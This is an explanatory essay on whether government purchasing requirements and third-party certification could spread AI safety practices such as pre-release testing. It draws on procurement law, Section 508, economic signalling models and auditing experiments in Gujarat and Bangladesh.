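# Procurement and supply-chain certification as a way to spread AI safety practices

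## How a purchasing requirement could carry a safety practice

Procurement is the buying of goods and services by a government or company from outside suppliers. Buyers can set conditions beyond price and performance, and governments have done so for decades to advance social aims, such as giving disabled people better access to computers. Buyers of artificial intelligence could likewise promote safety by buying only from vendors that test their models for dangerous behaviour, report accidents and protect their systems against theft. Such requirements might spread these practices through the industry, or vendors might just sign the required forms without changing what they do.

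Buyers can set terms for the most capable AI models now, while legislation on them moves slowly. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which developers may give the US government access to certain models up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The scheme is voluntary, and the order disclaims any mandatory licence. The procurement-law scholar Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, argues that this disclaimer does little to keep the scheme voluntary. The leading developers already sell to federal agencies and want to sell more, so an agency can make participation a condition of sale without a new law.

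### Terms

| Term | Meaning | Example in AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purchasing requirement | A condition a vendor must meet to win or keep a buyer's contract | A city buys chatbots only from vendors that report serious errors |
| Floor | A pass/fail condition of sale | The city rejects every bid that lacks a safety-test report |
| Discriminator | A feature that only improves a bidder's score | The city gives extra points for a safety-test report |
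| Attestation | A vendor's own signed statement that it follows a practice | A developer signs a letter stating that it tests each model before release |
| Certification | A statement by an outside body that a vendor meets a written standard | A certification company confirms that a developer meets ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI |
| Accreditation | Approval of the certifying body by a body that oversees certifiers | A national accreditation body approves that company to issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates |
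| Third-party audit | A check by someone who is neither the vendor nor the buyer, though the vendor often pays | A security firm checks, for a fee from the developer, who can copy its models |
| Flow-down | A contract term that obliges a supplier to impose the same duty on its own suppliers | An agency obliges a software company to demand incident reports from the developer whose model it uses |
| Management-system standard | A standard for how an organisation sets and reviews its procedures, as opposed to what its product does | ISO/IEC 42001 asks for a process for assessing risk and sets no limit on harmful answers |
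| Decoupling | A gap between formal policy and practice, or between practice and its intended result | A developer skips the tests its policy promises, or runs tests that miss the danger |
| Spillover | A change in behaviour outside the contracts to which a requirement applies | A developer starts testing for a government contract, then tests its consumer products too |
| Frontier model | One of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time | The newest models behind ChatGPT and Claude |

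American procurement lawyers often say that a contractor "certifies" its own compliance. Under the definitions above, this is an attestation rather than a certification, because nobody outside the firm has checked the claim.

### Five links

For a purchasing requirement to make AI safer across an industry, five things have to go right.

1. Leverage: the vendor wants the contract enough to change what it does.
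2. Reach: the demand arrives at the firm that controls the risk, which may be several contracts away from the buyer.
3. Truth: the attestation or certificate describes what the firm really does.
4. Effect: the practice, where the firm follows it, reduces harm.
5. Spread: the firm or its competitors adopt the practice outside the contract.

Doubts about each link compound. If each of the five links held with probability 0.8, given that the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would hold with probability 0.8⁵, or about one in three. Nobody has measured the real probabilities, but a policy can be weak even when every step it relies on is plausible. A certificate can also spread whether or not its claims are true or it has any effect. An empty certificate can become an industry norm, and it may do so more easily than a demanding one because it costs less to get.

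A buyer's power over a particular vendor depends on how much of the vendor's income the buyer provides and on whether the buyer could go elsewhere, so a large total budget does not guarantee it. Polsky and Doty (2024), in *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI*, put US federal purchases from outside contractors at nearly $700 billion a year. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, point to the US military, Walmart and Apple as buyers whose standards change how their suppliers work. But Polsky and Doty also describe an agency that was comparing bids for translation software when one vendor declared its accuracy figure proprietary and would not share it, even though the agency needed the figure to compare the bids.

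*Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence* (Sanchez-Graells 2023), a study of British policy, objects to "regulation by contract" in general, arguing that it presumes the public buyer is stronger than the contractor and writes the rules. Either assumption may be false for AI. The buyer has to discipline its own staff as well as the vendor, and it borrows standards that industry wrote. The vendor has the upper hand in setting the benchmarks and controls the self-assessments that follow, which could make the assessments less accurate as well as weaken the buyer's leverage.

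### Down the supply chain

Suppose a benefits agency wants an AI assistant to help its staff answer letters, and requires the underlying model to have been safety-tested before release. The agency buys the assistant from an integrator, a company that assembles software from other firms' products. The integrator rents the model through a cloud platform, which offers it under an agreement with the developer. Only the developer could have run those tests, but it has no contract with the agency.

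An agency's safety requirement can reach an AI developer even when the agency buys from an integrator that gets the model through a cloud platform. The agency writes the requirement into the solicitation, the document that invites bids. The integrator that wins the contract attests that its product complies. If the attestation is false on a point that matters to the contract, the integrator risks a suit under the False Claims Act, the federal law against defrauding the government. It therefore asks the cloud platform for a matching promise in their reseller agreement. The platform asks the developer for the same promise, so the developer ends up owing the platform a duty that the agency drafted.

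Tillipman expects contractors to pass on duties such as incident reporting, cooperation with audits and limits on training with government data, even where no clause requires it. Some clauses do require contractors to pass on terms. For example, the Department of Energy's 2026 terms on "unbiased AI" apply to subcontractors at every tier.

The promise can weaken at each hand-over. A small integrator may have to accept a large developer's standard terms. If the integrator has downloaded an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy, there may be nobody upstream to sign an agreement. Tillipman (2026) notes in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that, in defence contracting, the commercial agreement between integrator and developer may carry different rights and remedies from any agreement the developer has with the government.

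Buyers also choose which companies in the supply chain a requirement covers. The General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, proposed an AI clause in June 2026 that extended to developers outside the prime contract (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). The October version binds subcontractors only if they handle government data (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The chip maker Nvidia had argued that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". That rule is sensible for protecting data but poorly suited to pre-release testing, because the model's developer is the one who can do the testing, and a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers may never handle the data.

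### Three routes from preference to mandate

Tillipman describes three ways in which a voluntary safety scheme could become a condition of federal business, each with less formal authority and visibility than the last. Congress can write the condition into a statute that tells agencies what to buy. The president can issue an order, which the White House budget office turns into guidance and officials then write into the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal contracts. Officials can also authorise departures from that rulebook, which take effect before the regulations are updated.

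The least visible route is through individual solicitations. An agency buying an AI system gives bidders credit for having taken part in the government's evaluation scheme, or a contracting officer counts participation when judging whether a bidder is fit to perform. Tillipman thinks a discriminator like this is often more powerful at first than a floor that every bidder must meet, because vendors adjust before anyone has announced a mandate. The discriminator may later become a floor, as Tillipman says happened with the federal schemes for cloud security (FedRAMP) and defence contractors' cybersecurity (CMMC). Tillipman does not count the federal preferences that faded away, so these examples show that a discriminator can become a floor but not how often it does.

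Most agencies cannot test a frontier model themselves, so they have a practical reason to rely on a central evaluation. Having been through that evaluation then becomes a credential. But the June order's label of "covered frontier model" means only that a model is capable enough to need special handling. A hurried buyer could easily mistake that warning for a recommendation, even though the label doesn't show that the developer handles the model well.

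### Section 508 as a precedent

Tillipman's template for the statutory route is Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act. Congress added it in 1986 as a call for guidelines and made it enforceable in 1998. It requires federal agencies to buy and use information technology that people with disabilities can use, unless that would impose an undue burden. Vendors had to document how their products measured up. Other public bodies and large companies then began asking for the same document, and vendors found it cheaper to build accessibility into every product than to keep a separate federal line, so the federal rule became a baseline for the market. Disability:IN's *Integrate VPAT information and Processes* records that many US states put the Section 508 standards into their own purchasing rules.

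Yukins (2004) writes in *Making Federal Information Technology Accessible* that Congress never decided whether it wanted accessible computers for the government or for everyone, and that it ignored the cost. Many disability advocates wanted accessibility to be a minimum requirement, fearing that agencies would trade it away if it were only scored in bids. Yukins saw merit in scoring, which could encourage better technology without forcing important competitors out of the market.

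Regulators wrote no standard contract clause assigning the risk if a product fell short. An industry association filled the gap in 2001 with the Voluntary Product Accessibility Template, a questionnaire in which vendors describe their own products. Its format let vendors avoid plain yes-or-no answers, and so avoid a good deal of liability. Vendors could have challenged their competitors' claims, but according to industry anecdote they held back because their own products were also deficient. Yukins concluded that Section 508 had partially succeeded.

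Agencies are still more likely to require accessibility than to verify it. In GSA's *Findings*, published in March 2026, 48% of agencies reported that they almost always include accessibility requirements in technology solicitations, and 30% reported that they almost always verify what the vendor delivers. Agencies with better purchasing scores did not have noticeably more accessible technology when it was tested. Average conformance across government was 1.96 on a five-point scale, according to GSA's *Executive Summary*.

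Agencies wrote these reports about their own websites, documents and tools, so the reports can't establish what happened to commercial products. Tillipman offers no before-and-after measurement of those products, and Yukins attributes the claim of commercial spillover to "some observers". The paperwork spread, and accessibility plausibly spread with it, but any use of Section 508 as a model for AI should acknowledge that the spread of accessibility is unproven.

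### The case for and against governing by purchase

The main attraction of a purchasing requirement is that it can be introduced quickly. On 30 March 2026, California's governor signed an order, which needed no legislative vote, giving state agencies 120 days to produce certification requirements for AI vendors covering illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights. Purchasing requirements also rely on powers that agencies already have, and a vendor that fails to meet them is penalized by losing the sale.

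California's AI purchasing standards control access to state contracts, a much smaller market than the state's whole economy. Vendors also lobby against such requirements. Tillipman recalls that industry pushback narrowed the Pentagon's cybersecurity rules and slowed them for years. The consultant Cat Casey therefore overstates the power of procurement in Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* (2026), where she claims that the standards control access to the world's fourth-largest economy and that vendors cannot lobby such a requirement before it takes effect.

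The way purchasing makes rules is a weakness. In Tillipman's account of the military contracts, agencies settle public questions in private deals with single vendors. These deals lack the deliberation and durability of statutes and bind only those who sign. Outsiders see only fragments, scattered across thousands of solicitations and clauses, and the threshold for frontier models is classified. Casey, though enthusiastic, foresees 50 states with 50 conflicting standards. Polsky and Doty hope that vendors' dislike of making a different product for each jurisdiction will push buyers towards common terms, which is possible but requires the buyers to cooperate.

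Yukins observed that contracting officers, left to themselves, do not know how much accessibility to demand. They are unlikely to know how much safety to demand of a frontier model either. Tomei and colleagues, who favour market mechanisms, concede that compliance costs can keep smaller firms out.

A buyer with power over its suppliers will not necessarily use it to promote safety. In 2026 the Pentagon used its buying power to demand that vendors drop their own limits on lawful military use, which led to its dispute with Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Tillipman thinks contracts are weak at restraining what the government does with AI but highly effective at getting suppliers to do what it wants. If that is right, purchasing requirements will spread a safety practice about as far as the buyer wants. Tillipman proposes a published testing method with accredited outside assessors and a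 confidential annex for threat details, while Sanchez-Graells would give the job to an independent authority.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Contract terms and vendors' bid documents are the most direct evidence from the AI field. They record what buyers asked for and which firms had to agree, so they help assess leverage and reach. They provide little evidence about harm, and most are too recent to show much about spread.

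The best evidence on whether audit reports are true comes from experiments. A researcher can randomly change who chooses and pays an auditor, then repeat the measurements independently to see whether auditors report more honestly. Company disclosures can only reveal failures, such as a missing or copied statement, because even a full and well-written statement may be false. Researchers can use formal models to work out when faking a practice would cost a vendor less than adopting it, but not how many vendors fake it.

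Studying effect and spread calls for natural experiments, in which a rule applies to some firms or places but not to similar ones, so that researchers can compare injuries, violence or security breaches between them. The comparison is reliable only to the extent that the two groups are alike. Studies that compare certified firms with uncertified ones measure some of the same outcomes but are harder to interpret, because careful firms may be the ones that seek certificates. Most of this evidence comes from mines, factories and office buildings, so applying it to AI requires a further judgement about whether a link that held or failed there would do the same between a government agency and a model developer.

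## What economic and organisational theory predicts

An agency that buys an AI model can try it out, but can't watch the developer test it before release or see how well the developer guards it against theft. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used second-hand cars to show that when buyers can't judge quality, bad products can drive good ones out of the market.

The seller of a used car knows whether it is sound and the buyer doesn't, so good and bad cars sell for the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, who keep them. The average car on sale gets worse, buyers offer less, and more owners drop out. In one version of the model, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, sellers value each unit of quality at $1, and buyers value it at $1.50. At a price of $1, only owners whose cars are worth $1 or less to them will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality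 of 0.5 and is worth 75 cents to a buyer. At every price, the average car on offer is worth less to a buyer than the price, so no car is sold, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

Safety testing could decline if agencies pay as much for an untested model as for a tested one, because developers would earn nothing extra by testing.

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) groups the hidden qualities of AI systems by who could discover them. Outsiders can detect a "credence attribute", such as bias, by observing a system many times, and a certifier can do this on behalf of many buyers. Detecting a "Potemkin attribute", such as how thoroughly the developer tested the system, requires inside information. A buyer who requires pre-release testing therefore has to rely on someone with access to the developer's records.

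Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licences as remedies for hidden quality. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, and a brand name lets disappointed customers punish the seller by no longer buying the brand. Both depend on the customer eventually noticing a defect. But if an AI model helps a stranger to build a weapon, the harm may fall on people who never bought the model, perhaps years later.

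### What makes a certificate informative

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked when an employer can learn anything about a job applicant from a credential. In his example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2. An amount *y* of education costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones half as much. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a required amount of education and 1 to everyone else. Everyone gets the required education if the amount is below 1, nobody does if it is above 2, and only the more productive workers do if it is between 1 and 2.

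A certificate for AI vendors works only if it costs careless vendors more to obtain than careful ones. Filling in forms costs both about the same, so a certificate based on forms identifies firms that are good at paperwork, whether or not they are careful.

In Spence's model, employers learn how productive each worker is some time after hiring, and correct any mistaken beliefs about the credential. But serious accidents are rare, so an agency may never learn whether a certified developer was careful, and could trust a worthless certificate for years.

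An example with invented figures shows how much depends on checking. A contract is worth $10 million to a vendor. Adopting the required safety practice costs a careful vendor $4 million, because it already does most of the work, and costs a careless vendor $12 million. Either could instead comply on paper only, for $0.5 million. The agency catches a vendor that fakes with probability *p*, cancels the contract and imposes a $15 million penalty. The expected payoff from faking, in millions of dollars, is

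10(1 − *p*) − 15*p* − 0.5 = 9.5 − 25*p*.

The careful vendor earns 6 by actually complying, so it fakes compliance only if 9.5 − 25*p* is more than 6, which means *p* is below 0.14. The careless vendor would lose 2 by actually complying, so it would rather stay out and earn nothing. It therefore fakes compliance whenever 9.5 − 25*p* is more than 0, which means *p* is below 0.38.

| Chance of catching a faker | Careful vendor | Careless vendor | What the certificate tells the buyer |
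| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 0.38 | Complies | Does not bid | The holder is careful |
| 0.14 to 0.38 | Complies | Fakes | Nothing, since both vendors hold one |
| Below 0.14 | Fakes | Fakes | Nothing, and neither vendor follows the practice |

The thresholds depend on the penalty. Without the extra $15 million, the agency would have to catch 95% of fakers to keep the careless vendor out. With a penalty of $85 million, 10% would be enough. Heavy penalties can make up for weak inspection, as long as vendors expect the agency to impose them. But an agency that has built its work around one vendor's model may be unable to cancel the contract.

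Inspectors also fail some honest firms by mistake. Suppose a compliant vendor fails its audit with probability *e* and faces the same consequences as a faker who is caught. The careful vendor's payoff from real compliance falls to 6 − 25*e*, and the vendor prefers compliance to faking only if *p* exceeds *e* by more than 0.14. An inspector who fails honest and dishonest vendors equally often gives vendors no reason to comply, however strict the inspector seems. This is a worry for AI because methods of verifying safety and security were still under development in 2021, according to Cihon and colleagues.

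A certificate that sorts vendors perfectly may still not spread the practice. If the contract is worth $10 million, no amount of checking will make the careless vendor adopt the practice, because adoption costs more than the contract brings in, so the vendor sells to someone else. If the contract were worth $20 million, the careless vendor would earn $8 million by actually complying, and would do so once *p* passed about 0.33. A buyer who wants to get careless vendors to adopt the practice therefore has to offer them more business than compliance costs, or join with other buyers who ask for the same thing.

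### The auditor's conflict of interest

The chance of detection depends on auditors' skill and on whether they report what they find. If an auditor would notice faked compliance 60% of the time but reports only half of what it notices, *p* is 0.3 and the careless vendor in the example fakes compliance. If the auditor reported everything it noticed, *p* would be 0.6 and the vendor would not bid.

Vendors often choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to keep quiet about problems. If a vendor pays $200,000 a year and will stay for five more years if it passes, the auditor has $1 million of future fees at stake. If a false report has a 5% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the auditor $10 million in fines and lost clients, the expected loss is $500,000, so the auditor is better off financially if it keeps quiet. Honesty becomes the better choice once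 the chance of exposure passes 10%. Random re-inspection would raise that chance, while paying auditors centrally would take the fees out of the vendor's control. Researchers have run experiments on both.

Cihon and colleagues found this conflict in a Danish labelling scheme for IT security and data ethics, which was still being developed at the time. One organisation, funded by certification fees, was to write the criteria, review the applications and carry out limited audits.

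### Why firms separate policy from practice

The worked example treats a vendor as a single decision-maker comparing payoffs. Sociologists explain empty compliance differently. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because society expects them, and gain legitimacy and resources by doing so. To protect that legitimacy, they loosen internal coordination and control, and the formal structure becomes separated from daily work. An AI developer could set up a safety board and publish a policy that reassure its customers without changing how its engineers work.

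A firm can fail to follow its stated policies without anyone intending to deceive. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews at 17 multinational corporations and found that firms under identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Some did it deliberately, while in others the gap emerged from uncoordinated local decisions. A penalty for fraud deters deliberate faking, but it does much less when a developer's head office signs an attestation in good faith while a product team skips the tests. In that case, an inspection that showed the head office what its teams were doing would help more.

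A firm can also follow its policy faithfully and achieve little. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that this gap between means and ends has become more common and more consequential than the gap between policy and practice. When nobody knows which activities produce the desired result, organisations monitor the activities instead of the result. They grow more complicated internally, reform themselves continually, and often divert resources from their main goals. An AI developer's best safety researchers, for example, might spend their time documenting tests that no longer find anything.

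Closing one of these gaps can widen the other. Wijen (2014), in *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, considers voluntary sustainability standards, where outsiders struggle to observe what firms do, identify its effects and measure the results. Standard-setters use concrete, uniform rules and strong incentives to stop firms from complying only on paper. But such rules work badly for complex, varied problems and discourage firms from using their own judgement.

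AI safety is opaque in all of these respects. If a contract lists 20 tests, an auditor can easily confirm that the developer ran them, but a new model may be dangerous in a way that none of them detects. If the contract instead asks for "appropriate" testing, a conscientious developer can look for the new danger, but a careless one can call almost anything appropriate. Wijen's remedies include encouraging firms to adopt a standard's goals as their own and developing separate standards for particular circumstances. These reduce the trade-off but don't remove it, and an agency would find it hard to write an enforceable contract that requires a developer to adopt its goals.

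### Standards as clubs

Some firms pay to meet standards that no law or contract requires. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, explain this by treating a standard as a club. Members bear the cost of following the club's rules, and doing so produces a public benefit such as cleaner air. In return they share a good reputation, which outsiders can't use and which one member can use without leaving less for the others.

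In *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006), Prakash and Potoski use ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management systems, as their example of a club whose members share a reputation. Setting up a system and having an outsider audit it cost roughly $25,000 to over $100,000 per site. Some firms will be tempted to benefit from the reputation without doing the work, and if enough of them do, they could ruin it for every member. Prakash and Potoski conclude that an effective club needs monitoring and enforcement, for example through third-party audits, publication of the findings and sanctions for members who shirk.

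ISO 14001 has annual audits but few sanctions, and it doesn't require members to show better results, so the theory of faking predicts that it will have little effect. But *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) found that certified American plants cut their emissions more than uncertified ones, after statistical controls. Either weak checks have more effect than the worked example allows, or the controls missed some way in which the firms that joined were already different.

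Purchasing changes what firms gain from joining a club. Potoski and Prakash note that a reputation distinguishes its holders less as more firms join. Awarding bidders extra points for a safety practice has the same weakness, because the points cancel out when every bidder receives them. Making the practice a minimum requirement still gives vendors a reason to keep it, because a vendor that drops it loses its eligibility however many competitors have kept it.

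A minimum standard for winning contracts may reach different firms than a voluntary standard does. Prakash and Potoski found that ISO 14001, which is voluntary, appealed most to firms with middling environmental records and less to those with the best or worst records. A minimum standard would put pressure on all three groups, but only on firms that want the contracts.

In *Government Clubs*, Coglianese and Nash found that the government-run environmental programmes offering the most regulatory relief tended to have the fewest members, which they attribute to the programmes' design. An agency that offers substantial relief has reason to screen applicants strictly, which deters firms. A demanding AI certificate might attract few vendors for the same reason, and the agency would then have to choose between having fewer vendors to buy from and weakening the requirement.

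### When a practice spreads beyond the contract

A vendor that wants a contract can adopt the required practice for all its customers, or adopt it for one buyer and maintain a separate version for everyone else. It will choose the first course when

cost of adopting everywhere < cost of adopting for one buyer + cost of maintaining two versions.

Tillipman's account of accessible technology under Section 508 relies on this comparison. For AI, the result depends on which part of the business the practice belongs to.

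If an agency requires a developer to test its model for the ability to assist cyberattacks and to correct any problems found, the developer will correct the model for every customer. One training run produces the model they all use, so if testing and correction cost $3 million, the cost is the same whether one agency benefits or the whole world does. Keeping a second, uncorrected model would only add to it.

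Suppose an agency requires a vendor to hold its data on separate servers. This would cost $1 million for that agency alone or $40 million for all customers, and running two systems side by side would cost another $2 million. The vendor can satisfy the agency for $3 million and has no reason to spend $40 million, so the practice doesn't spread to its other customers.

A developer can sometimes split even a model-level practice between customers without paying for a second training run, by putting different filters and instructions around the same model. It can also split the practice by timing. If the contract requires only that testing come before delivery to the agency, the developer can release the model to the public in June, test it over the summer and deliver it to the agency in September. The contract affects the public release only if it requires testing before release to anyone. Adopting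 the practice everywhere would then delay the developer's entire business, so it might give up a small government contract instead.

### Two arguments about AI

Cihon and colleagues reviewed seven AI certification programmes and proposals, then rated four types of certification by their own judgement. They rated attestation by developers, which they call self-certification, low on how well its claims match the facts. They rated third-party certification of organisations high on this measure because auditors have established methods for it. They rated third-party certification of AI systems medium in the text but high in the summary table. No type scored above medium for achieving its intended goals.

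The high mark for certifying organisations depends on the assumption that existing auditing methods carry over to AI. They probably do for data security and record-keeping. An auditor can also confirm that a developer has a procedure for assessing risks, but this doesn't show whether the procedure would catch a dangerous model. Cihon and colleagues recommend emphasising governance criteria that will outlast the current technology, such as ethics training for developers. But these criteria are only indirectly related to how a model behaves, so a developer could meet them without making its models safer. Cihon and colleagues themselves warn about this kind of gap between means and ends.

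Certification also depends on demand for the certificates. Malta launched a voluntary scheme for AI systems in 2020, expecting demand from government purchasers, businesses and consumers, but it had received no applications when the source used here was written. A purchasing requirement could create that demand, but the test methods would still be missing.

Tomei and colleagues expect competition to spread safer practices. In their "virtuous cycle", an AI company that reduces risk attracts capital and wins more procurement contracts, and its competitors follow. Their example from procurement is NASA's Apollo programme, whose strict requirements set benchmarks for the aerospace industry for decades. But an agency buying an AI assistant is one of many customers, so it probably has less influence over suppliers than NASA had as almost the only customer for a moon rocket.

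The cycle also assumes that investors and customers care about the risks that matter to society. Tomei and colleagues value an AI investment as

RAV = E(X) − λσ(X),

where RAV is its risk-adjusted value, E(X) the expected private return, σ(X) the variability of that return and λ the investor's dislike of risk. As they acknowledge, E(X) leaves out harm to outsiders unless somebody adds it. Suppose a $3 million safety measure removes a 1% chance of $1 billion of damage to people who are neither customers nor shareholders. Society gains $10 million in expectation. If the developer would never have to pay for that damage, the measure lowers E(X) by $3 million and leaves σ(X) unchanged, so an investor using the formula would reject it. A public buyer can require the measure anyway, which gives government purchasing an advantage over the other market mechanisms that they recommend.

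Tomei and colleagues want standardised disclosures so that buyers and investors can compare risks. In their model, secrecy can raise or lower an investor's dislike of risk, depending on the sign of a parameter they don't estimate, so the model doesn't show whether disclosure would make investors more careful.

They also expect common metrics to prevent "safety washing", because they blame inconsistent metrics for superficial compliance in sustainable investing. Common metrics make claims easier to compare, but a comparable claim can still be false or irrelevant. For example, they propose measuring the computing power a developer spends on safety work each quarter, but a developer could raise that figure by running useless tests.

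### Predictions to test

Evidence from other industries, and the first evidence from AI purchasing, can bear out or contradict the following predictions.

| Prediction | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- |
| Where checks are weak and penalties rare, certified firms perform no better than similar uncertified ones | Firms improve after joining a weakly enforced scheme, and similar firms outside it do not |
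| Auditors whom the vendor chooses and pays report fewer failures than auditors whom someone else assigns and pays | Both groups prove equally accurate when a second inspector repeats their measurements |
| Laggards adopt a practice only if the business at stake exceeds their cost of adopting it | Firms with little to gain adopt costly practices |
| Where buyers reward written policies, policies multiply faster than practice improves | Independent measurements of practice improve as quickly as the paperwork |
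| Stricter, more uniform rules raise compliance more than they reduce harm | Harm falls in step with compliance |
| Practices built into a shared product reach other customers, while practices specific to one contract do not | Vendors keep a separate product for the buyer, or extend contract-specific practices to everyone |

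## Experiments and inspection records on third-party auditors

An auditor whom the vendor chooses and pays has a financial reason to overlook problems. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results of a two-year experiment that measured how much difference this makes. Four economists and the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India, arranged for someone other than the factory to choose and pay the auditors of some factories.

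### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered factories with a high potential to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator.

The formal safeguards were strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification, and a factory that filed no audit risked closure.

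Factories often paid less for an audit than the required measurements cost. They said they paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the experiment, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Before the experiment, regulators, auditors and factories told the researchers that audit reports were unreliable. The regulator gave the reports only a cursory review.

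The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked 233 of them at random for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the ordinary one. The reform had four elements:

1. Assignment: the researchers drew each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. Payment: a central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per factory, enough to cover real measurements and a small profit.
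3. Back-checks: staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to a random 20% of the audited sites, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
4. Accuracy bonuses: in the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

If each factory has an independent 20% chance of a back-check, the colleges have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of visiting at least one of ten factories where an auditor invented readings.

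Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of factories under the ordinary system, without warning the auditors that this could happen. For fine particles in chimney gas, the auditors had reported 93% of factories as within the legal limit, and 73% as just within it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The back-checks found 59% of the same factories over the limit. The auditors had apparently been inventing passing figures that were ordinary enough not to attract attention.

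The table shows the pattern across all pollutants, calculated from the estimates of Duflo and colleagues.

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap between the two | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform therefore removed about four-fifths of the false passes, mainly by changing how auditors behaved. Duflo and colleagues looked at audit firms that worked under both systems at once and found that the same firm's reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show a pollutant within the limit at a factory under the reformed system.

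Pollution was also lower under the reform, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), when surveyors measured emissions at factories in both groups about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. The size of the estimate depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the ordinary group, and it shrinks to 0.11 if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped.

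The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the factories that cleaned up were the worst polluters and most of them stayed over the limit. The pass rate therefore captured almost none of the reform's benefit. The worst polluters probably cleaned up because only they faced a serious risk of punishment if audits were honest. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in under 10% of cases when its inspectors found a reading less than one and a half times the limit, but in over 70% when the reading was more than ten times the limit.

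### What the Gujarat trial can't separate

Each factory in the reformed group received the whole package, so the experiment can't show which element produced the results. Duflo and colleagues make a plausible argument, which the trial didn't test, that the elements depend on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win business, and back-checks would do little to change that. If auditors had higher pay but no back-checks, they could keep the money and go on inventing readings. Random assignment would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking any measurements.

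The evidence on the bonuses is weaker because they started a year after the other reforms. Reported pollution in the reformed group had been falling, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. The ordinary group showed no such jump. The bonuses probably made auditors more accurate, although another change for the reformed group at the new year could also explain the jump.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of about $7,300. Their estimate of what factories spent on cleaning up covers only equipment. The trial lasted just two years, and over a longer period auditors might have colluded with the people who checked them.

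### Foreign buyers enforcing Bangladeshi law

Gujarat's regulator could cut off a factory's electricity, whereas a purchaser's main threat is to stop buying. A trial in Bangladesh shows what companies achieved with that threat.

In 2013 the Rana Plaza garment factory building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,134 people. The government then required every factory with at least 50 workers to have a safety committee with equal numbers of workers and managers. The committees had to meet and assess risks at least once a quarter. Factory owners resisted, and the government took more than two years to issue the detailed rules and did little to enforce them. The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a coalition of 29 clothing companies that included Walmart, Gap and Target, committed to enforcing the law on its own suppliers.

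The Alliance introduced its programmes in stages, which let Boudreau choose at random which factories would go first (*Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, 2024). Of the 84 factories in the study, 41 went through the programme straight away and 43 waited until the study was over. All but one of the factories already had a committee on paper, but only 15% of the committees had ever assessed risks.

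The Alliance trained four members of each committee for two days and approved a plan of required activities. For the next six months, the factory had to send evidence of each activity within two or three days of carrying it out, and the Alliance followed up with calls, emails and site visits. A factory that repeatedly failed to send evidence moved towards suspension, and would lose the business of all 29 companies if suspended. The threat was credible because the Alliance suspended 179 factories over its lifetime.

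At the second visit, about five months after the first, 56% of committees in the programme had assessed risks, compared with 15% of other committees. Programme factories scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on an index of legal compliance. The gain on a safety index was smaller, about 0.16 standard deviations. That index combined a checklist of factory-floor conditions, progress on building repairs, workers' safety knowledge, and workers' and senior managers' awareness of the committee. Most of the gain came from the checklist, on which an assessor recorded items such as machine guards and workers' protective equipment. Among the 62 factories with usable clinic records, 15 to 16% fewer workers visited the clinic each day in programme factories than in the others. Boudreau detected no loss of wages, jobs or productivity.

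Officially recorded injuries rose by about a quarter, though this could be due to chance. The increase was in minor injuries, and Boudreau thinks workers had become more willing to report them. If so, a buyer who relied on the official injury register would have concluded that the safer factories were more dangerous.

The compliance gain persisted three or four months after the intensive monitoring ended, but the safety gain had halved, and Boudreau could no longer distinguish it from zero.

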